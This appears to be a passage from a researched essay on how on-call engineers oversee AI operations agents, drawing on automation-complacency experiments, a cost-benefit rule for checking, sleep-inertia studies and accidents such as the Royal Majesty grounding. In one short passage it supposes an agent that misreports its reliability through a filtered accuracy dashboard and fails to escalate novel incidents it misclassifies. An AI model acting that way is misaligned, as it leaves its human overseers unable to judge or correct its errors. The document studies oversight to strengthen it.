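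### Attention as the common cause

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to how people direct their attention, which depends on the person, the situation and the automation. A busy engineer with a reliable agent looks at less of the raw evidence. When the agent is right, she saves some effort and nothing bad happens, which encourages her to look at even less next time. But if the agent is wrong, looking at less evidence can lead to an omission or commission error.

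This explains some findings about complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. If people checked less because they didn't know the machine's limits, explaining those limits should help a good deal, but habits of attention are harder to change by telling people about them.

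Eye-tracking studies support the attention account. Merritt and colleagues report that operators who miss automation failures look less at the part of the screen that shows the automated process. But people can also look at a reading while attending to something else, and complacency persisted when two research teams moved that part to the centre of the display, where people could hardly avoid seeing it.

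### Checking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this with a task that resembles incident response. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair while also logging carbon dioxide levels every minute and responding to a flashing icon. Most of the students had an aid that diagnosed each fault. To check its diagnosis, they had to click on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, which showed its reading for ten seconds. This let the software record what each student had looked at before accepting the diagnosis. The researchers had worked out beforehand which readings were necessary to confirm each fault and which were merely useful.

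In the first experiment, 42 students used the aid and 14 worked without it. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly. During that run the students looked at fewer and fewer of the useful readings but kept opening about 93.5 per cent of the necessary ones, which was an efficient way to save effort. They were less thorough with the most complicated faults, which they could confirm only by intervening in the system and watching the result. Students whose aid would also carry out the repair were especially likely to skip those interventions.

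Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Whether the aid only diagnosed faults or also recommended or carried out the response made no significant difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis.

Eleven of the 18 students who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. The timing suggests that they looked at the readings without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Students who missed the error moved through the readings at their usual speed, while those who caught it spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as one would expect of someone who has seen a number that doesn't fit.

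A second experiment tested the idea with 88 students. The simulation stopped right after the aid's final, wrong diagnosis, and the students were asked what they had just seen. Eleven had followed the diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain his decision. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

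The Kiro engineer who opens the query behind "customers affected" is doing the same kind of check. A log of her clicks would make it look as if she had verified the claim, even if she had not compared the number with the sentence.

### What a first failure changes

The second experiment also varied the length of the aid's good record separately from whether students had seen it fail. Half of the students got a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. The aid then gave all students either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students in each group followed that final diagnosis.

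| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the students who had never seen the aid fail, 20.4 per cent made the commission error, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had. Among the students who worked through all 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0 per cent. The students' stated trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking thoroughly even as their trust returned.

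The length of the record had no significant effect, which doesn't fit the usual explanation that each success makes people a little more careless. In this experiment, it mattered instead whether the student had ever seen the aid fail. The groups were small, though, and twenty successes in two hours may not affect people the way two years without a mistake would. Manzey and colleagues point out that the effects of experience normally develop over months and years, while their sessions lasted a few hours.

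All the students had been warned that the aid could be wrong, but seeing it fail once made them check it more than the warning alone had. This is the reason for training operators with deliberate failures. It also suggests that a new engineer who joins a team with a very reliable agent is especially likely to check it too little, because she will have heard that the agent makes mistakes but may never have seen one.

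### How much checking is right?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this whole line of research in *Attention and complacency* (2000). An operator with many instruments cannot watch them all at once, so even one who divides attention perfectly will sometimes miss a failure. Researchers therefore have to judge complacency by comparing how often an operator looked with how often a good operator would have looked. Manzey and colleagues adopted this standard by listing the necessary readings in advance. By that measure, the 11 students in the first experiment who opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis had checked enough information but processed it incorrectly.

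A simple norm for checking weighs the expected benefit of a check against its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the automation is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error in time, *L* the loss if the error goes through, and *c* the cost of checking. A check prevents the loss only if there is an error and the check finds it, so it saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average. It is worth making when

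*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The hard part is estimating *p* for an agent that has never been wrong. Suppose it has given *n* correct results and no errors. An engineer who started with no idea of its error rate could treat every rate *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. The probability of *n* correct results in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so she should now give more weight to low error rates, in proportion to that probability. Averaging *q* with those weights gives

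*p* = ∫ *q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ d*q* ÷ ∫ (1 − *q*)ⁿ d*q* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The estimate falls as the record grows, but it never reaches zero.

Here is the rule applied to invented figures. An agent has been right all 198 times, so *p* is 1/200, or 0.5 per cent. If there is an error, a check finds it 80 per cent of the time. A check takes five minutes and the outage costs $800 a minute, so each check costs $4,000.

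- If a wrong repair would cost $500,000, the check saves $2,000 on average, and the engineer should skip it.
- If a wrong repair would cost $5 million, the check saves $20,000 on average, and she should make it.

The break-even loss is $1 million. Checking stops being worth its cost after 98 correct results for the $500,000 repair, but only after 998 for the $5 million repair. So it is sensible to check less as the record of correct results grows, provided that the person also considers the stakes. An engineer who has learned to approve restarts at a glance should not approve a database migration the same way.

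Under the same rule, if the agent gets its 199th result wrong, its estimated error rate rises to 2/201, about twice the earlier estimate. The students who checked more after one failure were therefore adjusting in the right direction.

People who apply this rule, even roughly, may overestimate *d*. If they look without seeing, the check takes just as long but is nearly worthless, and *d* may be even lower when they are tired. The right response to a low *d* is usually to make the check easier to do well, for example by showing the two relevant times side by side, because skipping the check leaves the whole risk in place.

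The count of correct results can also be wrong. If nobody checked most of the 198, the engineer knows only that no error came to light. If a system recovers on its own just as the automation rolls back a change, the automation's diagnosis will look correct even if it was wrong. People who stop checking also stop collecting the evidence that would show they need to start again. An occasional check that seems wasteful under the rule may therefore be worth making because it helps them estimate *p*.

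Finally, the person who does the check may not be the person who bears the loss. The engineer gives up sleep to protect the company's $5 million, so she may reasonably apply the rule with her own interests in mind and check less than her employer would want.

### Why an overall record misleads the person who is paged

The formula for *p* assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. This is often false for someone on call, because incidents are filtered before they reach her. Google's AI Operator, for instance, handles minor incidents alone and calls a person when it cannot find the cause.

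Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an agent faces 1,000 incidents in a year. It mishandles 0.2 per cent of the 950 routine ones and 30 per cent of the 50 novel ones.

| Type of incident | Number | Error rate | Expected errors | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 0.2% | 1.9 | 99.8% |
| Novel | 50 | 30% | 15 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 1.69% | 16.9 | 98.3% |

If the agent closes routine incidents itself and pages an engineer for novel ones, its dashboard can correctly show that it is right 98.3 per cent of the time even though its proposals for novel incidents have a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. Suppose the check is the same as before, with a cost of $4,000 and a possible loss of $100,000. The overall error rate implies that checking saves only about $1,350 on average. For novel incidents, however, it saves $24,000 on average, six times its cost, and an engineer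 who trusts the dashboard will skip it.

Improving the agent on routine work makes the problem worse. If it stopped making routine errors, its overall record would rise to 98.5 per cent, but the paged engineer would gain nothing. Real escalation doesn't separate novel incidents from routine ones so cleanly. If the agent also paged people for 50 of the routine incidents, it would be right about 85 per cent of the time on the cases they saw. It would also fail to page anyone for some novel incidents because it misclassified them as familiar, which is what Hochstein fears.

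The engineer's own experience is a better guide than the dashboard, but she gets little of it. If 30 per cent of the proposals she sees are wrong, there is still about a one-in-six chance that the first five will all be right. She would then have seen no errors, and the company accuracy figure would be 98.3 per cent. A team can easily correct this by reporting the agent's accuracy on escalated incidents separately.

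### Does better AI make people less careful?

The older experiments used fixed aids and mostly students or other novices. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, an economist, tested professionals with a machine-learning aid in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 CVs each. He gave a random subset of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm and randomly varied the quality of those recommendations.

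The recruiters with the better algorithm assessed candidates less accurately than those with the worse one. Those with the worse algorithm spent more time on each CV, put in more effort and were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically. They also got better at working with their algorithm over time. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that expertise does not protect against it.

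The rule for checking implies that people should put in less effort when they have a better aid. But if accuracy is the goal, they should reduce their effort only as far as the aid makes up for it, and these recruiters reduced it further. This result is stronger than the finding that people miss more of a reliable aid's errors, because the recruiters and the better aid together did worse overall.

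In both hiring and incident response, a skilled person receives a recommendation and can save effort by not reading the available evidence behind it. The differences are large, though. A CV does not change while a recruiter reads it, and no alarm is ringing. An engineer usually learns within minutes whether a mitigation has worked, whereas a recruiter may wait months to find out about a candidate, so the engineer has more chance to notice that her agent is unreliable. She will also have to explain a bad decision to colleagues the next morning. The experiment is good evidence that professionals adjust their effort to the quality of an AI system, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on call. It also isn't a reason to install a worse agent, since most of the benefit of an operations agent comes from the incidents that no person reviews.

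### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. Its officers believed they were in a shipping lane about 17 miles away. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a loose cable.

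The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at noon the day before, with its autopilot steering by GPS. About 52 minutes later, the GPS antenna cable separated from its connector. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading, and the autopilot no longer corrected for wind and current. Over the next day and a half, an east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship steadily west of its track.

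The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm. From then on, its small display showed "DR" and "SOL", for dead reckoning and an invalid satellite solution. The officers knew what these letters meant, but none noticed them before the grounding. The receiver could also have triggered a separate alarm, but nobody had connected one.

The officers relied on a louder alarm in the autopilot, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position. Earlier GPS faults had usually set it off, so the officers had good reason to think the GPS position was accurate when the alarm was silent. On this voyage, the GPS was also dead reckoning, using the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot. The two positions agreed almost perfectly, so the alarm stayed silent while both drifted away from the ship's true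 position. The NTSB describes the officers' habit as a "primary/backup inversion", in which people come to depend on the backup warning and stop looking at the primary indicator.

The officers did plot the ship's position every hour, and the master, who commanded the ship, repeatedly visited or telephoned the bridge. But both the hourly positions and the ship's position on the radar map came from the GPS, so each check compared the GPS with itself. The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which used radio signals from land stations and showed the true position at the grounding site. The second officer, who had the last watch, treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer, who had the watch before, testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that nobody was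 deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

There were plenty of other signs that evening:

- At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane. It was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he did not mention this to the master or to the second officer who relieved him.
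- From about 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on Nantucket, and ships in the lane cannot normally see them. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing.
- The second officer never saw the next buoy. He told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".
- Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The ship sailed through it and grounded at 22:25.

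A depth alarm might have warned the bridge crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it at zero, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3 metres.

The NTSB ruled out fatigue. The second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two hours before this one. The NTSB suggested that because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, the officers may have believed they didn't need a second, independent source of position. It cited the 1993 experiment as evidence that people monitor automation poorly. The NTSB was right to say "may have believed", since investigators can't observe a motive, and it also blamed poor training and the design of the bridge system. But the second officer's answer about the buoy supports this explanation. According to the GPS position, the buoy had to be there, so he suggested that the radar might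 not have picked it up instead of questioning the GPS.

Under the rule for checking, even a perfect three-year record would not have justified skipping the hourly comparison with the Loran-C. If, on a generous assumption, the GPS had been right for all of the roughly 26,000 hours the ship had been in service, the chance of an error in the next hour would still have been about 1 in 26,000. If a comparison would find an error nine times in ten, and the loss would be the accident's actual cost of $7 million, each comparison was worth about $240. It would have taken an officer about a minute.

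The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that if the equipment worked perfectly, the navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system". It proposed automating the supervision too in the next stage of development. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty already did part of this, and the officers trusted it for the same reason they trusted the GPS.

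## What do being woken and working through the night do to judgement?

People who have just woken up think slowly and make worse decisions, for anything from a few minutes to more than an hour. People who have been awake all night can usually still do routine work, but they cope badly with surprises. Hilditch and McHill (2019), in *Sleep inertia*, a review of the research, explain both effects with a model of three processes:

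- The pressure to sleep builds up with every hour awake and falls during sleep.
- The body clock promotes alertness by day and sleep by night, whatever the person has been doing.
- Sleep inertia is strongest at the moment of waking and then fades.

Sleeping too little for several nights builds up a sleep debt. An engineer paged at 03:05 has sleep inertia and may also have a sleep debt from earlier nights, although a few hours in bed have relieved some of her pressure to sleep. The circadian low affects both her and the control-room operator, who has been building up that pressure for many hours.

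These impairments make each other worse. Hilditch and McHill describe an experiment in which people took a two-hour nap after 6 to 54 hours awake. Being awake longer made sleep inertia much worse after naps at around 03:00, but had less effect after naps at around 15:00.

### A fire alarm in a sleep laboratory

*The effects of sleep inertia on decision-making performance* (Bruck and Pisani, 1999) reports the experiment that most closely resembles being paged at night. A fire alarm woke 12 people twice in one night, once from deep sleep and once from REM sleep. Each time, they immediately had to fight a simulated forest fire on a computer.

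An earlier manuscript, the Fire Code Reform Centre's *The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (1997), describes the task. Participants aged 18 to 30 used one truck and one helicopter, which they had to refill at dams, to try to save trees and ten houses while the wind changed. They had practised for an hour beforehand. After each alarm they stayed in bed, in very dim light, and played ten three-minute rounds. Their score was the share of the landscape they saved, minus what would have survived if they had done nothing. The table gives their average scores as a percentage of what the same people scored after being awake for some time.

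| Minutes after waking | From deep sleep | From REM sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 51% | 65% |
| 3–6 | 75% | 83% |
| 6–9 | 68% | 97% |
| 9–12 | 74% | 75% |
| 12–15 | 96% | 104% |

Twelve people are enough to show that the initial drop is real, because it was large and the experiment compared each person with themselves, but too few to measure its size or duration precisely. The manuscript's test statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 29 to 72 per cent of normal for the first three minutes after deep sleep. For minutes 12 to 15, the interval is about 84 to 109 per cent of normal, so it is unclear whether the participants had recovered by then.

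The two versions of the paper also differ in their conclusions. In the manuscript, the impairment after deep sleep lasted 12 minutes, and the stage of sleep made no significant difference. In the published paper, Bruck and Pisani conclude that inertia lasts at least 30 minutes, with performance still as much as 20 per cent below normal at the end of that time, and that people perform significantly worse in the first nine minutes if woken from deep sleep. In both versions, performance halved in the first minutes, and this is the safest result to rely on.

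An engineer who gets up and turns on the light might do better than someone playing in bed in the dark. But the participants knew that an alarm would wake them, and they had just practised the task.

*Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023), a review of 70 studies for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), found only one other study that tested decision-making. Its participants were short of sleep and had to plan a response to a simulated military attack immediately after waking early in the morning. Eight out of ten failed, and four could not deal with a sudden change in the scenario. In a comparison group that slept until morning, three out of ten failed. Both groups retained their logical and highly trained skills. The exercise combined sleep loss, the circadian low and sleep inertia, so it can't show how much each contributed, but being paged at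 night can combine them too.

Studies are about evenly split over whether sleep inertia affects simple or complex tasks more, according to a review by Fischer and colleagues. The review includes driving-simulator studies in which people slept for 15 to 20 minutes while the car drove itself, then had to take over. They reacted about three seconds more slowly than when awake, but everybody took control, even when they had only 15 seconds to do so. They then steered badly for three to five minutes, drifting by as much as 25 centimetres. In the same simulator, drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent had drifted by 5 centimetres. If incident response is like driving, an engineer who has just woken up could press a stop button in time but would be less fit to manage a four-stage traffic shift.

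### The time of night and earlier short nights

Scheer, Shea and colleagues (2008) tested whether the time of waking matters in *An endogenous circadian rhythm in sleep inertia results in greatest cognitive impairment*. They kept 12 adults on a 28-hour day for seven cycles, which shifted their sleep relative to the body clock and let the researchers wake them at every phase of it. They woke each person three times per sleep period and gave two-minute addition tests over the next 20 minutes.

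Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, was 3.6 times larger in the biological night (about 23:00 to 03:00 for the participants) than in the biological afternoon. The stage of sleep they woke from did not explain the difference. The worst period began several hours before the body clock's lowest point, so a page at 01:00 won't necessarily be easier on an engineer than one at 05:00.

Sleep debt also makes sleep inertia worse. In *Chronic sleep restriction greatly magnifies performance decrements immediately after awakening* (McHill, Hull and colleagues, 2019), 26 people lived in a laboratory for more than a month. Some could sleep for the equivalent of 5.6 hours in every 24, and the others for 8. Within two minutes of waking, the sleep-restricted group performed about 10 per cent worse than the others, and they still performed worse as the inertia faded. The difference was greater during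 the biological night.

Ten per cent is much less than the halving that Bruck and Pisani found, although the tests were different. The short sleepers also felt no sleepier than the others, which is more worrying. An engineer at the end of a fortnight of poor sleep may respond to a page worse than she did at the start without feeling any different.

### How long sleep inertia lasts

Published estimates of how long sleep inertia, the impairment after waking, lasts range from no time to four hours. A relatively encouraging estimate comes from a study of 43 anaesthetists over 75 night shifts in intensive care in Sweden, which the sleep researcher Raymond Matthews presented at a conference in 2019. According to the limbic, a medical news site, portable monitors recorded the doctors' sleep, and the doctors took short tests of attention, memory and mental arithmetic after waking from naps. Most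 of the impairment was gone within about 12 minutes.

The result is valuable because it comes from doctors at work in the conditions that matter. But 5 per cent were too impaired to complete the tests, 15 per cent did not sleep, and a real call woke 25 per cent before anyone could test them. If those groups did not overlap, the estimate covers only slightly more than half of the doctors. Leaving out the most impaired also makes recovery look faster than it was. A doctor who naps during a shift may sleep less deeply than an engineer at home in bed.

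Another hospital study, included in Fischer and colleagues' review, found slower reactions for 60 minutes after waking. Its participants were junior doctors who had slept an average of about 2.2 hours while on call. Each doctor took the test only once, so the researchers had to infer how recovery progressed by comparing different people.

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. In one experiment, people who woke at 04:00 from a 30-minute nap recovered on a symbol-matching test within 15 minutes but were still impaired on a test of sustained attention after 47 minutes. Some studies compare people with their own rested daytime performance, while others compare them with their performance just before the nap, when they were already tired, which makes recovery look quicker. Several studies tested people only every half hour, so they could not time the recovery closely. Half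 of the 12 studies that examined deep sleep before waking, a popular explanation for bad sleep inertia, found a link.

People's own impressions are also a poor measure of how well they are performing. In 23 of 30 studies, how sleepy people felt did not match how well they performed. Hilditch and McHill describe one in which people rated their performance as better after a night-time nap when it was worse. An engineer who sincerely says on the phone that she is wide awake may be wrong.

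There is also a mathematical reason for the different estimates. Inertia fades quickly at first and then ever more slowly, so it has no clear end. Researchers often describe it with an exponential curve,

*I*(*t*) = *I*₀ × e^(−*t*/*τ*),

where *I*₀ is the impairment on waking, *t* is the time since then, and *τ* is the time the impairment takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its initial level. Jewett, Wyatt and colleagues (1999), in *Time course of sleep inertia dissipation in human performance and alertness*, estimated *τ* at 1.17 hours, or 70 minutes, for mental performance. On that curve, 84 per cent of the impairment remains after 12 minutes and 65 per cent after 30. Another study, which tested short-term memory, put *τ* at 18 minutes, which would leave 51 per cent after 12 minutes and 19 per cent after 30.

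Participants in Jewett and colleagues' study woke at their usual time in the morning after eight hours in bed. Hilditch and McHill point out that the body clock was making them more alert over the same hours, so part of their slow improvement may not have come from sleep inertia wearing off. At night the body clock makes people less alert. Fischer and colleagues describe a study of soldiers woken at 01:00, whose reaction speed was 79 per cent of normal on waking and had fallen to 73 per cent after 18 minutes.

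EASA was assessing flights on which one pilot would fly while the other slept, and it needed a single figure for how long sleep inertia lasts. It had assumed that the average was 30 minutes and that the woken pilot should not act or make decisions in that time. Fischer and colleagues examined whether this was justified. In 36 of the 45 studies that measured duration, the impairment had gone by 35 minutes, and they recommended 35 minutes as the reference value.

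The 30-minute assumption was therefore about right but slightly short. Thirty-five minutes is better treated as a limit that covers four studies in five than as an average, because many of the studies found much shorter durations. People who recover slowly may need longer, since the studies mostly report group results. Fischer and colleagues could not determine which tasks a pilot can safely do before the 35 minutes are up. Nearly all the evidence comes from healthy adults in laboratories, and Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon (2024), in *Sleep inertia in aviation*, consider the studies too small and too varied to combine statistically. They call any extrapolation to pilots hypothetical, and extrapolation to engineers is hypothetical too.

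### Air Canada flight 878

In January 2011, on an overnight Boeing 767 flight from Toronto to Zurich, a first officer who had just woken up overrode an autopilot that was working correctly (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, *Aviation Investigation Report A11F0012*).

At 00:40 Toronto time, over the Atlantic, the first officer said he needed a rest. Air Canada allowed pilots to nap in their seats for up to 40 minutes, followed by at least 15 minutes without duties so they could wake up fully. The captain let him sleep longer to give him a substantial rest. At 01:55, after 75 minutes, the captain's radio call to air traffic control woke the first officer, who didn't feel altogether well.

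A US Air Force transport was approaching from the opposite direction, 1,000 feet below. The captain told the first officer about it to avoid startling him. The first officer looked out and mistook the planet Venus for the other aircraft. The captain explained again that the traffic was straight ahead and 1,000 feet lower. When the first officer saw the transport's lights, he thought it was above and descending towards them, and he pushed the control column forward to avoid a collision.

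On this aircraft, 24 pounds of force on the column overpowers the autopilot, and he pushed with 80. The nose went from 2 degrees above the horizon to 6 degrees below it, and people not wearing seat belts were lifted out of their seats. The captain saw the altitude falling, disconnected the autopilot and pulled back. Within 46 seconds, the aircraft had dropped 400 feet below its assigned altitude, climbed to 400 feet above it and levelled off. Fourteen passengers and two flight attendants were hurt.

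The collision-avoidance system had given no warning, because there was no danger. Its display showed the other aircraft's position, and the first officer had been trained to read it. But he had been awake for only about a minute, and he relied on a point of light in a dark sky instead of the display. In a simulator, investigators found that an observer could not see such a light move up or down until the two aircraft were 15 seconds apart.

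The board concluded that the first officer probably had severe sleep inertia. He had woken from a long nap in the middle of the night by his body clock, and his sleep the night before had been interrupted. Even so, he had reported for duty feeling well rested, after nearly eight hours in bed and a two-hour afternoon nap. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of the flight, so the investigators had no recording of the conversation, but the flight data recorder captured the push on the column.

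The first officer could override the autopilot and acted quickly, but he misunderstood the situation. The officers of the Royal Majesty had made the opposite mistake by trusting an instrument over what they could see from the bridge. Engineers woken by a page can also make the first officer's mistake, for instance if they see one alarming graph and halt a traffic shift that is working.

The captain meant well by involving the newly woken pilot straight away. Other Air Canada pilots told investigators they thought the 15-minute recovery period was for catching up on the state of the flight. They knew the term "sleep inertia" but didn't realise how badly it could affect a pilot just after waking. A colleague who gives a newly woken engineer a summary and an urgent question is doing much the same as the captain did.

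### Working through the night

For the operator on shift, the main problem is the long time awake. Horne (2012), in *Working throughout the night*, points out that a person may have been awake for up to 24 hours by the end of a first 12-hour night shift. He argues that well-trained staff handle most critical decisions well because they have foreseen them, but that so long without sleep can impair their response to the unexpected.

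Laboratory research long seemed to show that sleep loss damages attention but has little effect on decisions. In Washington State University's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, the psychologist Paul Whitney contrasts this with the big problems that sleep loss causes in real decisions. He explains that real decisions require people to keep learning from the results of their own actions, which the usual tests leave out. For example, an operator who shifts traffic to another data centre must notice if it starts to overload and change the plan. A tired operator may choose the right first step but stick with it for too long.

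Tired people may also fail to see problems coming. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik tested naval officers in a complex simulator exercise, once rested and once after a long period of too little sleep. Lack of sleep severely impaired their ability to foresee important problems at the start of an operation. Much of an operator's value on a quiet night lies in anticipating such problems.

Basic reactions also slow down. *Sleep loss and performance of anaesthesia trainees and specialists* found that trainees reacted more slowly after night shifts than after day shifts. At the end of a night shift, they did worse the longer they had worked, the longer they had been awake, and the more sleep they had lost.

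Operators often start their first night shift after a full day awake. Before later shifts they have usually slept during the day, but that sleep is often short, so their sleep debt grows. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes an experiment in which people slept for five hours a night for a week. Their performance deteriorated from day to day, and one recovery sleep did not restore it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada notes that the body clocks of pilots who work nights only occasionally do not adapt, and that these pilots' performance is likely to suffer at night whatever countermeasures they take.

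A fourth night after three days of poor sleep may therefore be more dangerous than the first, even though the operator has been awake for fewer hours. Performance tests can't show how many more accidents to expect, but there is some accident evidence for sleep inertia. Hilditch and McHill cite an analysis of more than 400 US Air Force accidents, in which those involving pilot error were most common in the first hour after waking.

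### Sleep while on call

The engineer can sleep badly even if her phone never rings, because listening for it may delay her sleep or make it lighter. *On-call work and sleep* (Gupta, Dominiak and colleagues, 2022) reports that on-call workers' sleep is regularly disrupted, particularly when calls wake them.

Some nurses, emergency workers and helicopter pilots stay awake to avoid sleep inertia, according to the Sleep Research Society's *Fighting grogginess after sleep* (2023). The society warns that this can backfire, because people need sleep to be alert and perform well.

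The effect of worrying about being woken is less clear. Fischer and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which people went to bed expecting either a stressful or an easy task if the researchers woke them. Nobody woke them, and the expected stress made no difference to their performance in the morning. But both groups expected a call, so the study could not compare a night on call with a night off.

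Even a little lost sleep matters if it happens every night. If an engineer sleeps an hour less each night because she is on call, by the end of the week she has a sleep debt that worsens her sleep inertia when a page wakes her. A count of pages would miss this, because she loses sleep even on nights when no page comes.

### Remedies for sleep inertia

The most effective remedy is to wait. The Sleep Research Society advises people to wait at least 20 minutes after waking before any important decision or safety-critical task. But in the earlier invented example of an outage that costs $800 a minute, that wait costs $16,000. If a wrong repair would cost $500,000, waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a wrong repair by more than 3.2 percentage points. If a wrong repair could cost $5 million, the reduction need only exceed 0.32 points. While waiting, the engineer can read or take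 small steps that are easy to undo.

Fischer and colleagues scored each remedy on its effectiveness, the quality of the evidence and its practicality in a cockpit, and caffeine scored highest. All five studies of caffeine they reviewed found that it helped. In the most relevant one, soldiers woken at 01:00 chewed gum containing 100 milligrams of caffeine. They reacted faster than they did after chewing placebo gum, but only from about 12 minutes after waking. Hilditch and McHill therefore conclude that caffeine taken on waking may shorten sleep inertia but does not reduce it in the first few minutes, when it is worst.

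Caffeine works better if people take it before a short nap, because it has begun to act by the time they wake. An operator can plan a nap this way, but an engineer who drinks coffee at bedtime in case she is paged will sleep worse. Coffee after the page can also keep her awake once the incident is over.

The evidence for light is weaker. Fischer and colleagues rate light just below caffeine and find it more promising at night than by day. Blue light may be the most effective but can shift the body clock, while red light seems to help without doing so. Four years earlier, Hilditch and McHill knew of only two studies of light after waking, both done in the daytime, and neither found a significant improvement in measured performance. Ordinary room light is not enough. In the study by Jewett and colleagues, people were impaired on waking even if they got up, showered, ate breakfast and turned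 on the lights.

In one experiment, a 30-second cycling sprint after waking at 02:00 reduced sleepiness but did not improve performance. Such a remedy could do harm if it persuades someone that they are ready to decide. In another study, people who were woken by an alarm at 04:00, put on a firefighter's jacket and shoes, and walked quickly to the test room performed no better than people whom staff had woken gently. This does not support the common belief that the adrenaline of an emergency clears the head, but the stress was mild, and a real emergency might have more effect.

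Planned naps can help an operator through a long night, but they also cause sleep inertia. Naps of 20 minutes or less mostly avoid it, but they may also help less. Hilditch and McHill cite an experiment in which neither a 10-minute nor a 30-minute nap ending at 04:00 improved performance over the next two and a half hours.

Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, reports a trial of 27 trainee doctors on 24-hour shifts. Those who took a 30-minute nap performed 7 per cent better in a simulated cardiac arrest after the shift than those who only rested quietly. But Fischer and colleagues found that in 14 of 21 studies, people who had just woken from a nap did worse than people who had stayed awake. Of the 12 studies that also tested the nappers later, 10 found a benefit, which lasted between half an hour and four hours. An operator who naps therefore needs a colleague to watch the system during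 the nap and for about half an hour afterwards.

*Medical staff working the night shift* recommends a nap of one to two hours in the afternoon before the first night, which leaves time for sleep inertia to wear off before work begins.

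## Do tired people rely on automation more?

Very few experiments have measured both fatigue and how much people check automation. Many writers on automation assume that tired people rely on it more, but the most direct experiment found the opposite. The assumption is plausible, because checking takes effort that tired people try to save, and people who doubt their own judgement have a reason to rely on the machine's. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the end of a shift among the conditions in which clinicians are least likely to catch the errors of a generally reliable aid. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* says that fatigue makes complacency worse.

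### A night on the life-support simulator

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, whose students had looked at readings on a simulated life-support system without taking them in, also ran the simulation at night and published the results in 2011. Each of 32 engineering students in Berlin did one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another, a week earlier or later, from 4 to 8 a.m. Motion sensors confirmed that the students got up at 8 a.m. before each session, so they began the night session after about 20 hours awake and during the circadian low. They averaged 4.7 on a seven-point sleepiness scale at night and 2.4 by day. Their reactions slowed only modestly, from 293 to 309 milliseconds.

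The main task and the two side tasks were the same as before. Each session had five 40-minute blocks. The students worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and an aid diagnosed six faults in each of the other three. For half of the students, the aid only named the fault. The other half had a higher degree of automation, in which the aid also carried out the whole response once they confirmed it.

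The students checked the aid more at night. They took 22.7 seconds between the alarm and the repair order, compared with 19.6 by day, and opened 97 per cent of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent. Slower thinking could explain the extra seconds, but it doesn't explain why they opened more readings. Their caution didn't make them reject good advice either. With the aid, their first repair order was right for more than 98 per cent of faults, both by day and at night.

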